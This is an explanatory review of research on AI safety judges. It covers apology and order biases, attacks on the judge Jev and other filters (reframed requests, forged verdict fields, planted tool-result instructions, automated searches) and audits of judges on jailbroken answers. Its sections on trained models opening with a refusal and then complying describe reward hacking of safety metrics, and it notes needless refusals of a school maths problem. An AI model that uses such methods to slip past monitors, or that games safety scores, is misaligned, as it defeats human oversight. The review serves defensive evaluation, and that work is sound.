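The researchers set the temperature to 0, but some judges still made different choices when given the same pairs again. GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its choices, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%, while the other eight each changed 1.6% or less. These changes mostly cancelled out, and no win rate moved by more than 0.6 percentage points. Shifts of several points in the second test are therefore too large to be noise of this kind.

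The judges agreed with the human verdicts on 62% to 71% of pairs, and none reached 60% on self-harm. Different instructions may explain part of the disagreement. The researchers encouraged the annotators to pick the higher-quality answer when two were equally safe, but told the judges to call a tie.

Judges that agreed more often with human annotators were not reliably less swayed by apologies. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often and strongly favoured apologetic copies, while Command R Plus, which tied for the lowest agreement, was almost unaffected. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if most of the safe answers in a human-labelled set contain an apology, a judge that has only learned to spot apologies will agree with people most of the time.

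### What the 98% measures

In the table, the "same answer" columns give a net win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons where the judge chose the altered copy minus the percentage where it chose the original. An unbiased judge would score 0. The "two models" columns give the change in win rate in percentage points.

| Judge | Apology, same answer | Apology, two models | Longer, same answer | Longer, two models | Agreement with people |
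|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 1 | 0 | 66% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 8 | −1 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −5 | −1 | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −22 | −2 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −5 | 0 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −12 | −1 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −25 | −1 | 67% |
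| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −14 | −1 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −9 | −1 | 69% |

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a later study of judges, cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant as showing that an apologetic opening shifted preferences "by up to 98%", a figure that also appears in their abstract. This is the net win rate for GPT-4 Turbo in the first test, which their table gives as 97. GPT-4 Turbo therefore chose the answer with the apology over an otherwise identical one in at least 97% of comparisons.

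That does not mean the apology would change 98% of verdicts on answers that really differ. In the second test, it moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 15 points. The two results are compatible because even a weak preference can settle almost every comparison between otherwise equal answers, as long as it is enough to stop the judge from calling a tie. The 97 shows that GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apology very consistently, while the 15 better indicates how much that preference matters when the answers differ in other ways.

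A 15-point shift is still large. If two equally safe models each won half the comparisons, the one that apologised would appear to win 65% to 35%. Nine of the 11 judges shifted by more than 2 points, eight of them in favour of the apology. The ninth, Command R, shifted 8 points against it, and the researchers don't explain why.

Extra length had little effect. Most judges mildly preferred the shorter copy in the first test, and no win rate moved by more than 2 points in the second. This goes against the common belief that judges favour long answers, but Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that the longer answers in earlier studies could also have been better. Their own instructions may also have reduced the effect of length, because one of the two worked examples given to every judge shows an answer next to a longer rewording of it, with "tie" as the correct verdict. Judges might be more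 sensitive to length without that example.

The order of the answers had the largest effect in the second test, at up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured whichever answer came second. An evaluator can cancel this bias by running every comparison in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't cancel the effect of an apology, because the apology moves with its answer. Fake sources slightly lowered an answer's win rate with most judges, by at most 8 points, and the closing offer of help never changed a win rate by more than 2 points.

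### Larger models and panels of judges

Larger judges were not reliably more resistant to bias. When the two answers came from different models, the apology shifted the larger judge less in four of the five families (for example, 4 points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 10 for Claude 3 Haiku). The exception was GPT-4, where the smallest model shifted by 12 points and the two larger ones by 13 and 15. When the answers were identical, there was no clear pattern by size. The order of the answers biased the smaller Llama, Command R and Mistral models less than the larger ones, while the reverse was true for Claude and GPT-4.

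These findings provide little evidence about current models. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a brief refusal had almost no effect on how Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled single answers, but that result doesn't show how the model would compare two similar answers.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant then had three panels of judges decide by majority vote. One panel contained the larger models, another contained the smaller ones, and the third contained Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They chose Command R Plus for its robustness and the other two because both agreed well with people and had opposite order biases of about the same size.

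When the smaller models voted as a panel, they agreed with the annotators on 70% of pairs, while none exceeded 69% alone. The panel of larger models reached 71%, the same as its best member. The trio reached 70% and was the most robust of the three panels. It was much less sensitive than the typical single judge, but the apology and the order of the answers still affected it.

The trio's members could offset each other's order biases, but Sonnet and Llama both favoured the apology. Their net win rates of 46 and 66 mean that they chose the apologetic copy in at least 46% and 66% of comparisons respectively, so they must have chosen it together in at least 12%. In those comparisons, it had a majority regardless of Command R Plus's vote. The trio's result may also overstate its performance somewhat, because the researchers picked its members using their scores in the same tests.

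A vote among judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes, and dedicated judges make many of the same ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 harmful answers that the commercial judge Jev had confidently passed. Llama Guard 3 also missed 15 of them, and WildGuard missed 16. If Llama Guard 3's errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3.

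### Could a developer train a model to sound safe?

Adding the apology in this experiment requires no access to the judge and no search for effective wording, so anyone who controls a model's answers could use it to win comparisons. This result wouldn't help a user trying to get past a live filter, because a filter doesn't compare answers. However, similar refusals also mislead some labelling judges.

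A model could also gain this advantage without its developer intending it. Models often apologise when they refuse, and one that has learned to apologise before complying would look safer than an equally harmful one that hasn't. A developer who trained a model to win comparisons might reinforce this habit without noticing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* says the apology effect lets models "hack" safety metrics through tone. However, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't train any models, and no study seems to have shown a developer improving a comparative safety score this way.

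A polite tone alone probably wouldn't be enough. The closing offer of help is polite without refusing anything, and it had almost no effect on comparisons between models. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that, with labelling judges, additions that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers and moral reflections, flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. Additions that also made a new claim, including the refusal, flipped 6.2% and 5.3%. The developer would probably have to train the model to open with something like a refusal and then answer anyway, which would be obvious to anyone who read the answers.

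Training against a judge can change a model's tone. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic trained models on another model's judgements of which answers were less harmful. With too much of this training, the models added stock reassurances to most of their answers to hostile prompts. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that a model trained against a small judge became long-winded and excessively polite, though that judge assessed dialogue rather than safety. According to *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026), a model trained only on adversarial prompts can also learn to put refusals before its answers to harmless questions, including a school maths problem.

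Lee and colleagues came closest to showing the whole process, using a judge that labels single answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B twice, giving answers to harmful requests a higher reward the less harmful WildGuard rated them. On HarmBench's test requests, the jailbreak success rate fell from 28.7% to 4.0% in one run and 6.3% in the other. A second judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also checked the answers the model gave during training. In the first run, harmful answers that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01% of all answers to harmful requests. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The rise in the second run was smaller and could be due to chance.

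The model did become safer overall. The figures for the first run imply that gpt-oss-120b classified about 10% of the answers to harmful requests as harmful early in training and about 3% later. But WildGuard confidently classified about a tenth of those harmful answers as safe at the start and two thirds of them later, so a safety test scored by WildGuard would have exaggerated the improvement.

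Nobody checked these answers by hand, and the second judge may have been too strict. In other runs, where Jev supplied the reward, two annotators reviewed answers that Jev had confidently passed and a different judge, Qwen3Guard, had flagged. Only 13.3% of those answers received a final label of harmful.

Some developers avoid scoring a model with the judge used to train it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small Qwen model with Qwen3Guard as the judge, then measuring its safety with two other judges to reduce the risk of "metric hack". One of them, WildGuard, is easily misled by refusals.

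## One set of attacks against eight systems in 2026

In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Nankai University and Zhongguancun Laboratory published an experiment to find out whether Jev, a new commercial judge, is easier or harder to fool than the alternatives. They gave eight systems of three types the same altered texts and the same rules.

The texts were users' requests, results returned by software tools, and emails. None was a target model's answer, so the failure rates can't be compared directly with those for restyled or padded answers.

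### Jev and the systems compared with it

Jev, sold by TypeSafe AI, takes material from a developer and questions with a fixed set of possible answers, and returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. A question can ask for a yes or no, a choice among up to 255 options, or a score on a scale of two to ten levels. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the company's founder, Almeida (2026), advertises it as a hundred times faster and more efficient than ordinary language models, and suggests using it to detect jailbreaks and check other models' outputs. He also describes its probabilities as calibrated, which normally means that answers with a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

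TypeSafe acknowledges in its documentation that hostile text can change Jev's answers, but Li and colleagues found no measurements there. They tested version 1.13.0. TypeSafe's later blog post, *Jev*, announces an improved version 1.14.0, which may behave differently.

Five of the other systems were general-purpose judges: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and three versions of the open-weight model GLM (5.3, 5.2 and 5.1). The researchers ran the last two systems, the classifiers Llama Guard 3 8B and Prompt Guard 2, on their own computers. Prompt Guard 2 is a much smaller Meta model that looks for jailbreaks and planted instructions, and they ran it in two sizes.

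### Same text, same questions, same thresholds

The systems worked on up to four tasks, with 100 cases per condition in most tests. In the first, request moderation, they read harmful requests from JailbreakBench and harmless ones on matching topics. In the second, they looked for instructions that an attacker had planted in a software tool's output. In the third, they chose whether an AI agent should finish its user's task or follow the planted instruction. In the fourth, they sorted phishing emails from legitimate ones, drawn from a public collection of 18,650 emails.

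The researchers prepared fifty alterations in thirteen groups and made more than 64,000 calls to the judges. For each case, they gave every judge the same altered text. Jev received it directly, while the general-purpose judges received it with Jev's questions rewritten as instructions.

For request moderation, those questions came word for word from TypeSafe's published guide. Four are yes-or-no questions about jailbreaks, harmful requests, medical advice and self-harm. The fifth asks how much harm would follow if the chatbot complied, on a scale from 0 to 3. A request passes only if the probabilities for all four yes-or-no questions are below 0.35. Otherwise it goes to human review, or is blocked if the jailbreak or harmful-request probability is at least 0.70 or the harm score is at least 2. For tool results and emails there was only one question, and the threshold was 0.5.

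Li and colleagues count a text as flagged unless the judge passes it. Their main measure is the judge-attack success rate.

Holding the questions and thresholds constant controls the comparison, but it isn't neutral, because TypeSafe wrote both for Jev. A developer using GPT-6 Astra might well write different instructions. The general-purpose judges also had to write their probabilities into their answers, because the service the researchers used to access them didn't return the models' internal probabilities. Li and colleagues say this may make these judges look less robust than they are.

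### Detection, false alarms and changes of verdict

The table shows how the six judges did on unaltered requests. The second-to-last column gives the share of verdicts that changed when a judge evaluated the same request again.

| Judge | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Verdicts changed on rereading | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 1.0% | 0.7 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 7.5% | 4.6 s |
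| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5.5% | 3.9 s |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 5.8% | 11.1 s |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 4.8% | 8.7 s |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 8.6% | 23.9 s |

Jev was by far the fastest and raised the most false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests (95% interval 19% to 36%). That figure includes requests sent to human review as well as those blocked. The harmless requests in the test resemble harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic is probably much lower. Jev's interval does not overlap GLM-5.2's (4% to 15%), but it overlaps those of both GPT judges.

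This task excluded the two local classifiers because they return a single label and can't answer Jev's set of questions. The tool-result task included both, and Llama Guard 3 also judged the emails.

To measure stability, the researchers sent every unaltered request and email to the judges twice more. On emails, Jev and Llama Guard 3 never changed a verdict, while the general-purpose judges changed between 1.5% and 5.2% of their verdicts. Li and colleagues report an overall range of 4.0% to 8.6% for these five judges, but their table shows lower values for all three GLM models on emails.

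An attack counts as having an effect only if it changes more verdicts than would change without it. A 5% success rate could be chance against GPT-6 Astra, which changes 7.5% of its verdicts when nothing is altered, but against Jev it would be almost entirely due to the attack.

The comparison is rough because the rereading figures count every change of action, including a block that becomes a review and a harmless request that becomes flagged, while an attack succeeds only if a flagged harmful text passes. Still, an effect smaller than the rate at which a judge changes its action on rereading is not evidence that the attack did anything.

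Jev's stability depends partly on the thresholds. Its severity score changed on 75% of rereadings, but usually by too little to cross the threshold of 2, so the action stayed the same.

### Instructions, excuses and forgeries in requests

In the simplest attacks, the attacker tells the judge that a request is harmless or gives a respectable reason for making it. These attacks got at most 1% of flagged requests past Jev and at most 6% past any general-purpose judge.

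The 6% came from GPT-6 Astra, when the sender claimed a professional purpose. Li and colleagues call this a small but real effect because its 95% interval (1% to 13%) excludes zero. It does not count as real by their own standard, though, because GPT-6 Astra changes 7.5% of its verdicts on rereading.

Jev also reads structured data, in which each piece of information has a named field. An attacker who can add fields could forge the result of an earlier safety check. Eight forgeries of this type, including ones that imitated Jev's own output, got no requests past Jev. Two of them raised the probability Jev assigned to a jailbreak, by 0.10 and 0.15. The general-purpose judges passed up to 9% of requests, which is close to their normal variation.

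Because Jev answers several questions in one call, the researchers also checked whether an attack on one answer would change the others. These attacks moved the other answers by only 0.01 to 0.04 on average, compared with up to 0.20 for the GLM judges. But one of them, which denied a specific kind of harm, got 6% of flagged requests past Jev, a small effect but larger than Jev's instability can explain.

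### One reframing that passed the GPT judges

A different kind of sentence had a far larger effect on request moderation. The original request stays in the message, but the attacker asks only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing and gives an educational reason for asking. GPT-6 Astra passed 56% of the requests it had originally flagged, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 54%. The GLM judges passed between 15% and 28%, and Jev passed 9%.

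GPT-6 Astra and Jev each flagged 79 of the 100 harmful requests before the reframing. After it, GPT-6 Astra missed about 44 of those 79 and Jev missed 7. The difference between Jev and the two GPT judges is too large to be chance, but Jev's interval (3% to 15%) overlaps GLM-5.1's (8% to 23%) and touches GLM-5.3's.

Li and colleagues point out that these passes may be correct. The user is now asking why people do something harmful rather than how, and answering the message as written would do little damage. On this reading, the GPT judges assessed the answer requested, while Jev assessed the harmful request within the message. If so, the sentence is only partly a judge attack, because it changes what the user is asking for as well as how the judge assesses it.

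A follow-up experiment that tested the two parts of the sentence separately supports this reading. The general-purpose judges passed 32% to 57% of flagged requests when the message asked only for an explanation, and at most 6% when it gave only the educational reason. Asking for something different thus seems to have mattered more than giving a reason. For the three GLM judges, adding the reason even weakened the attack. GLM-5.2, for example, passed 55% without it and 26% with it.

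The test of the excuse was not quite fair, because the researchers also replaced the request for an explanation with a demand for full detail, which would make a judge more likely to classify the text as harmful. The excuse might have done better without that demand.

Neither part alone got anything past Jev. Jev's average severity score fell from 2.53 to 2.23 when the message asked only for an explanation, and the researchers warn that a slightly stronger sentence could take it below 2. But under the policy they describe, a severity below 2 only changes a block to a review. To pass, a request also needs low probabilities on the four other questions, so Jev was further from failing than the severity score alone suggests.

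Nobody checked what a chatbot would write after a judge passed these messages. If the chatbot gave only reasons, the GPT judges were right and Jev was too strict, which would fit Jev's high rate of false alarms. If the chatbot also gave the method, the GPT judges missed more than half of what they had previously caught. The 56% figure is therefore weak evidence that a typical GPT-based filter fails this often.

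### Harmless padding, translation and encoding

Surrounding flagged requests with 1,000 to 16,000 tokens of harmless text got at most 5% of them past any of the six judges, but the researchers later found a flaw in the experiment.

The researchers had planned to compare requests near Jev's threshold, where padding should matter most, with requests far from it. Only 5 of the 79 requests that Jev had flagged were close to the threshold, too few for a comparison, so they took their "near" group from the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which are short and blunt. These prompts turned out to be farther from the threshold than the "far" group, with an average distance of 0.87 compared with 0.71, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

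The experiment shows that padding doesn't make a judge classify a request as safe if it already considers the request clearly harmful, but not what padding does to borderline requests. The result doesn't contradict the failures Eiras and colleagues found, because they attached a long refusal to an answer. When She and colleagues added neutral Wikipedia passages to requests, more verdicts changed than in this experiment, but mostly with older judges.

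After translation into Chinese, 8% to 14% of flagged requests passed as safe, with no clear difference between judges. In a first attempt, the rates were 8% for Jev and 23% to 38% for the general-purpose judges. But the model doing the translation had silently refused 43% of the requests, so many of the judged texts presumably contained no harmful request, and the judges were right to pass them. The gap disappeared once the researchers had translated every request.

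This mistake could easily occur in other studies of judges. Researchers often use a language model to rewrite harmful material, and that model may remove the harm or decline the task. The judge is then right to classify the output as safe, even though the result looks like a successful attack.

Other ways of disguising the letters had mixed results. Jev passed 9% and 10% of its flagged requests under two of them, its worst results in this group. But it was the only judge to pass none when the researchers replaced letters with lookalikes from another alphabet.

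### Planted instructions in tool results

Jev and the general-purpose judges found 95% to 98% of the instructions planted in tool results, with no false positives. Llama Guard 3 found 30%, with a false positive rate of 9%. This is unsurprising because its categories describe harmful content, and an instruction hidden in a document may not be harmful in itself.

Prompt Guard 2 is meant for this task, but it gave almost every planted instruction a score near zero. At the default threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged none of them. The researchers lowered the threshold until 4% to 5% of clean results raised false alarms. The larger version then caught 64% of the planted instructions, and the smaller version caught 11%. Operators who install such a classifier with its default threshold could get almost no protection.

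When the judges had to choose an action for an agent, none chose the attacker's more than 1% of the time, but the planted instruction affected Jev's probabilities more than the others'. It raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.064 on average for Jev, while the largest average rise for a general-purpose judge was 0.015. This shift doesn't change the choice while the probability stays low, but it could when the choice is already close.

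Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, reached a similar result with 510 cases from the same source. They gave Jev alone a choice of actions that included the correct one and the attacker's. The planted instruction raised the probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 on average, but Jev chose that action in only 9 cases (1.8%). After an automated search for better wording, Jev chose it in 18 cases (3.5%).

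The attack became weaker when it openly told Jev to disregard its earlier instructions, and Jev never chose the attacker's action. Wu and Lim note that such phrases strengthen attacks on some models that write text, so an attack developed against one kind of system may be counterproductive against another.

The few successes were also concentrated in certain cases. The search succeeded in all 13 cases where Jev was almost undecided at the start, but in only 1 of the 468 where Jev clearly preferred the right action and the attacker's text was only part of a larger document. The researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, but it would fit with attacks pushing Jev modestly towards the wrong answer.

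### Forged verdicts on phishing emails

Phishing was harder for the judges to detect even without an attack. Jev flagged 62 of 100 phishing emails, GPT-6 Astra 64 and GPT-5.6 Sol 61. The GLM judges flagged 77 to 81, and Llama Guard 3 flagged only 52. Llama Guard 3 also flagged 10% of legitimate emails, while the others flagged at most 1%.

The forgeries that had failed against Jev on requests worked on some flagged emails. A forged result of a safety check got 19% of them through, a forged verdict from an imaginary moderation service got 24% through, and the two together got 29% through. There were only 62 flagged emails, so these rates correspond to about 12, 15 and 18 emails, and the differences could be due to chance.

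The combined forgery got 33% of flagged emails past GPT-6 Astra and 28% past GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 8% to 11% past the GLM judges. Assuming the forgery didn't also make the judges flag phishing emails they had missed, Jev would have caught about as many of the 100 phishing emails as the two GPT judges (43 or 44 each), and the GLM judges would have caught about 70 to 75.

Forged fields that gave a verdict on the email itself got at least 10% of flagged emails past Jev, while those that only claimed some authority had approved the email got 3% to 5% past.

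Li and colleagues suggest that the results for requests and emails differ because Jev is robust when it has a clear rule to check and weaker when it must form an overall judgement. In request moderation, the judge can check a text against a list of hazards. In phishing detection, it has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together, and no single clue is decisive.

That is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways. A phishing email passes as soon as its probability falls below 0.5, while a request must fall below 0.35 on four questions. Jev gave most of the harmful requests very high probabilities, so an attack had to lower them further. It may have given the emails less extreme probabilities, since it missed 38 of them even without an attack. A test with borderline requests, or with emails that Jev rates as almost certain phishing, would separate the two explanations.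 The researchers note that their conclusion is based on one judgement-based task and one collection of English emails.

How far the result applies to a real mail filter depends on how the developer builds it. The experiment placed the forged fields beside the email in the judge's input. An attacker who can only write the email's text can't normally add such fields, but could include similar wording in the text. The attack applies more directly to systems that copy structured data from outside, such as another service's output, straight into the judge's input.

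### One sentence against Llama Guard 3

The highest success rate in the experiment was against Llama Guard 3, a dedicated judge. The researchers added one sentence that gave each phishing email an innocent purpose and left the rest of the email unchanged. Llama Guard 3 then missed 62% of the emails it had previously caught. The same sentence got no emails past Jev and between 0% and 28% past the general-purpose judges.

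Llama Guard 3 originally caught only 52 of the 100 emails. It then missed 62% of those, or about 32, and still caught about 20, so its false negative rate rose from 0.48 to about 0.80. Chance variation can't account for any of the increase, because its verdicts on emails never changed in repeated runs.

The combined forgery succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, about half as often as against Llama Guard 3, and left GPT-6 Astra with 43 detections. Llama Guard 3 lost the most to the attack, and it was already the weakest phishing detector beforehand, so an operator relying on it would have had a poor filter even without an attack.

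A sentence of the same kind had the opposite effect on Prompt Guard 2. When the researchers added it to tool results containing planted instructions, the larger version flagged 100% of them, up from about two thirds. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to find injected instructions treats any remark about the text as suspicious. They conclude that a classifier isn't robust just because it was built for safety, and that its reaction depends on what it learned to recognise.

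These tests measured only the filter. An attack that got past the filter could still fail if the recipient saw the added sentence, found the email odd and ignored it.

### Automated searches and a much higher failure rate

A fixed set of alterations tests a judge against an attacker who doesn't adapt. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search that used the judge's responses to try to improve an altered request. They ran it on the 50 flagged requests closest to each judge's threshold.

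Out of 50 requests, the search got 5 past Jev and 11 past GPT-6 Astra. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference. When the search program received only the judge's final action, without its probabilities, it got 4 requests past Jev and 14 past GPT-6 Astra, so hiding the probabilities did not clearly protect either judge. On phishing emails, the searches succeeded on 6 or 7 of 50 against Jev and 13 to 20 against GPT-6 Astra.

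Jev seems to do better on these counts, but the researchers caution that most of the search material came from attacks that already worked on general-purpose judges. GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent verdicts may also have helped the attacker, because each new attempt is another chance for the model to pass a borderline request by accident. Jev's speed helped the attacker too. A full search against it took about 200 seconds and cost five US cents, compared with about 1,600 seconds for the same search against GPT-6 Astra.

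In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained far worse results for the same version of Jev. They assembled 862 questions from eight areas, including customer support, content moderation and checks on AI agents, and attacked those that Jev answered correctly. With a more extensive search, their attacks made 46.3% of these answers wrong. When they repeated unaltered questions, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong.

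The effect varied widely by type of attack. Rewording a sentence or substituting synonyms changed 8% to 9% of answers, while direct commands changed up to 92.0%. Arguments that contained a mistake but no command changed 77.2%. These are more troubling for filters that look for suspicious instructions, because the arguments contain no instructions to detect.

Direct instructions got at most 1% of flagged requests past Jev in one experiment but overturned most of its answers in the other. The search explains much of the difference. In a sample of cases where Hu and colleagues compared a single attempt with the full search, the single attempt changed 13.1% of answers and the search changed 43.2%. But single attempts with commands still succeeded about a quarter of the time, so the questions must matter too. Many of the questions Hu and colleagues used concern everyday decisions, such as what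 a customer is asking for, and the text contains no harmful request for Jev to detect. A changed answer in their experiment also doesn't necessarily mean that a harmful text passed as safe.

The 46.3% may be somewhat too high. An edit can change the right answer to a question, in which case Jev should change its answer too. Hu and colleagues used language models to remove such cases, which made up 28% of the altered texts. Counting those texts as failed attacks would lower the overall rate to 32.3%. Some invalid attacks probably remain, because another model's judgments differed from the reviewers' about a quarter of the time on a sample of 52 disputed or successful cases. Even 32.3% is slightly above the highest success rate that Li and colleagues measured against Jev, 29% for the combined forgery on emails. It is about three times their highest rate on requests.

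Li and colleagues mention this benchmark, but their figures seem to come from an earlier version. They report that an unsupported opinion in the text changed 12.1% of Jev's decisions. In the revised version, that kind of attack changed 57.5%.

Hu and colleagues also tested a working request filter in the open-source software Agentgateway. The filter uses Jev and blocks a message if Jev scores it 2 or higher on a scale from 0 to 3. One known jailbreak prompt scored 2.5. After they added a misleading argument and left the prompt's instructions in place, it scored below 1.9 and got through in all three trials. The test doesn't give a failure rate, because it used a single prompt and they had many altered versions to choose from. But it shows that an attack developed elsewhere can get a request past Jev in the setting where the fixed forgeries had all failed.

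Eight openly available models of the same type share Jev's weakness. The altered texts changed 34.0% to 51.7% of their correct answers, although the search hadn't used any of those models.

### Whether low confidence reveals the failures

Jev returns a confidence from 0 to 1 with every choice or score. For a choice among n options the formula is

confidence = (n × largest probability − 1) / (n − 1)

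With two options, a largest probability of 0.85 gives a confidence of 0.70. If both options have a probability of 0.5, the confidence is 0. For scores, confidence also depends on how far the probabilities spread across the levels.

Li and colleagues tested whether an operator could catch successful reframings by sending every verdict with a confidence below 0.7 to a person. Reframing led to a milder action for 19 of the 79 requests that Jev had flagged. Twelve of these went from block to review and 7 passed. Only one of the 19 still had a confidence of 0.7 or more, and it was among those sent to review, so the rule would have sent all 7 that passed to a person.

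Seven cases are too few to establish that the rule is reliable. Even if a third of all such passes had high confidence, seven in a row without one would occur about 6% of the time. The researchers also applied the test only to this reframing. They call it the strongest attack on Jev, although the forged verdicts on phishing succeeded two to three times as often. It is unknown whether Jev passed those emails with high confidence.

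The benchmark by Hu and colleagues gives reason for doubt. They used a stricter cutoff of 0.8 on questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently. After the attacks, 58.7% of the answers were still above the cutoff, and 23.5% of those were wrong. So 13.8% of all attacked questions (58.7% × 23.5%) would have led to a wrong decision with no human check. Of the answers above the cutoff, 81.6% were wrong for flawed arguments and 98.1% for the strongest commands. Raising the cutoff to 0.99 reduced the overall share of wrong answers to 7.9%, but left only 37.7% of answers above it.

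In *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026), Jev's confidence generally separated its right answers from its wrong ones fairly well. A randomly chosen wrong answer had lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one about 83% of the time. When the error came from an outdated summary in the input, that figure was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because Jev followed the summary without noticing that it was out of date. A forged verdict is also a conclusion that someone else has put into the input, so Jev may be just as confident when it follows one, though no one has measured this directly.

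Sending uncertain cases to people gives an attacker another target, the reviewers' time. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, 41.3% of answers that Jev would otherwise have settled alone fell below the cutoff. Li and colleagues tried to create extra work by adding a sentence to make harmless requests sound more alarming. The share that the GLM judges flagged rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. Jev and the GPT judges showed no change beyond their normal variation.

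## Judges checked against human labels on answers produced by jailbreaks

Judges also make mistakes on answers from jailbroken models when nobody has tried to mislead the judge. Some of the misses recorded after an attack would have happened anyway, so the attack's effect is hard to interpret without knowing how often judges make these mistakes.

Several groups have compared judges' verdicts on jailbroken answers with human labels. The judges' measured accuracy ranges from about 50% to more than 90%, largely because the groups used very different samples.

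### Labels for answers that another judge had flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit by researchers in Munich and Montreal, reports the most pessimistic figure. The researchers drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench and put them to four open-weight models, ranging from Gemma 3 1B to Qwen3 32B, in five ways. The simplest was to send the plain request many times, and the other four were known jailbreak methods. GCG and GCG-REINFORCE add a string of characters found by an automated search, best-of-N sends up to 10,000 slightly scrambled copies of the request, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

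People then rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted answers rated 3 or more as harmful. The researchers rated 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the rest. When they checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings, they agreed with 95% of them on whether the answer was harmful.

The audit covers three distribution shifts that may cause a judge that did well on ordinary answers to do badly on jailbroken ones. In an attack shift, the jailbreak distorts the answer, so it no longer resembles the harmful text the judge was trained on. In a model shift, the answers come from a model that writes differently from those used to validate the judge. In a data shift, the subject matter changes. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

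The four judges were HarmBench's classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. The researchers tested their accuracy on 2,746 of the answers, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every combination of model and method, so random guessing would score 50%. The judges averaged 57% across all the requests (one chart's caption gives 53%).

No single shift explains the errors. When both models were given plain requests, HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Answers from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge overall, and accuracy also varied by subject.

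Choosing a different threshold would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers, JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful answer higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 64% of the time under GCG and 48% under GCG-REINFORCE. The researchers conclude that judges are on average "only slightly better than a random coin-flip" in this setting.

### Why 50% is the wrong benchmark for this sample

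People labelled only answers that another judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. The researchers did this because most jailbreak attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. But people never saw the harmful answers that judge missed, so the audit can't give an overall false negative rate.

Most of the labelled answers were harmless, so nearly four out of five answers flagged by the first judge were false alarms. The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 5,205 is 78% of the 6,642 total. The paper also says that each rating from 1 to 5 was rarer than the one before. This fits the counts, because the two harmless ratings must then cover at least 40% of the answers, well above the reported 22%.

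If a sample contains only answers that one judge flagged, and half of them are harmful, a second judge that always agrees with the first scores exactly 50%, however accurate it is on other answers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are harmful, and the first judge catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. It is right about 900 answers, so both judges are 90% accurate. If people label only the 180 flagged answers, the second judge flags all of them and is right about 90, or 50%.

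The low scores show that the four judges had great difficulty telling the first judge's real detections from its false alarms. This is a serious problem for jailbreak research, where flagged answers count as successes. However, a judge reading every answer from a jailbreak test would not necessarily be wrong about half of them.

### Errors that several judges share

The obvious remedy is to ask more judges. To find out whether agreement among the four judges was a sign that they were right, the researchers calculated a concordance score for each answer. If p is the share of judges that call the answer harmful, the score is

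concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

with 0 log₂ 0 taken as 0. It is 1 when all four agree, about 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. High concordance did not reliably mean high accuracy. For several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. Averaging their scores didn't bring them clearly into line with the human ratings either.

To measure how much the judges' errors overlap, the researchers also tested each judge on the answers that the other three had all misclassified. If the errors were independent, each judge's accuracy would have stayed about the same. For three of the four judges, it fell from 51–59% on the balanced sample to 17–30% on these answers. The panels of judges that compared pairs of answers had a similar problem with apologies.

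This is strong evidence against using a second judge of this kind to remove the first judge's false alarms. It is weaker evidence about a panel that reads every answer from the start, because the sample contains only text that one judge had already classified as harmful.

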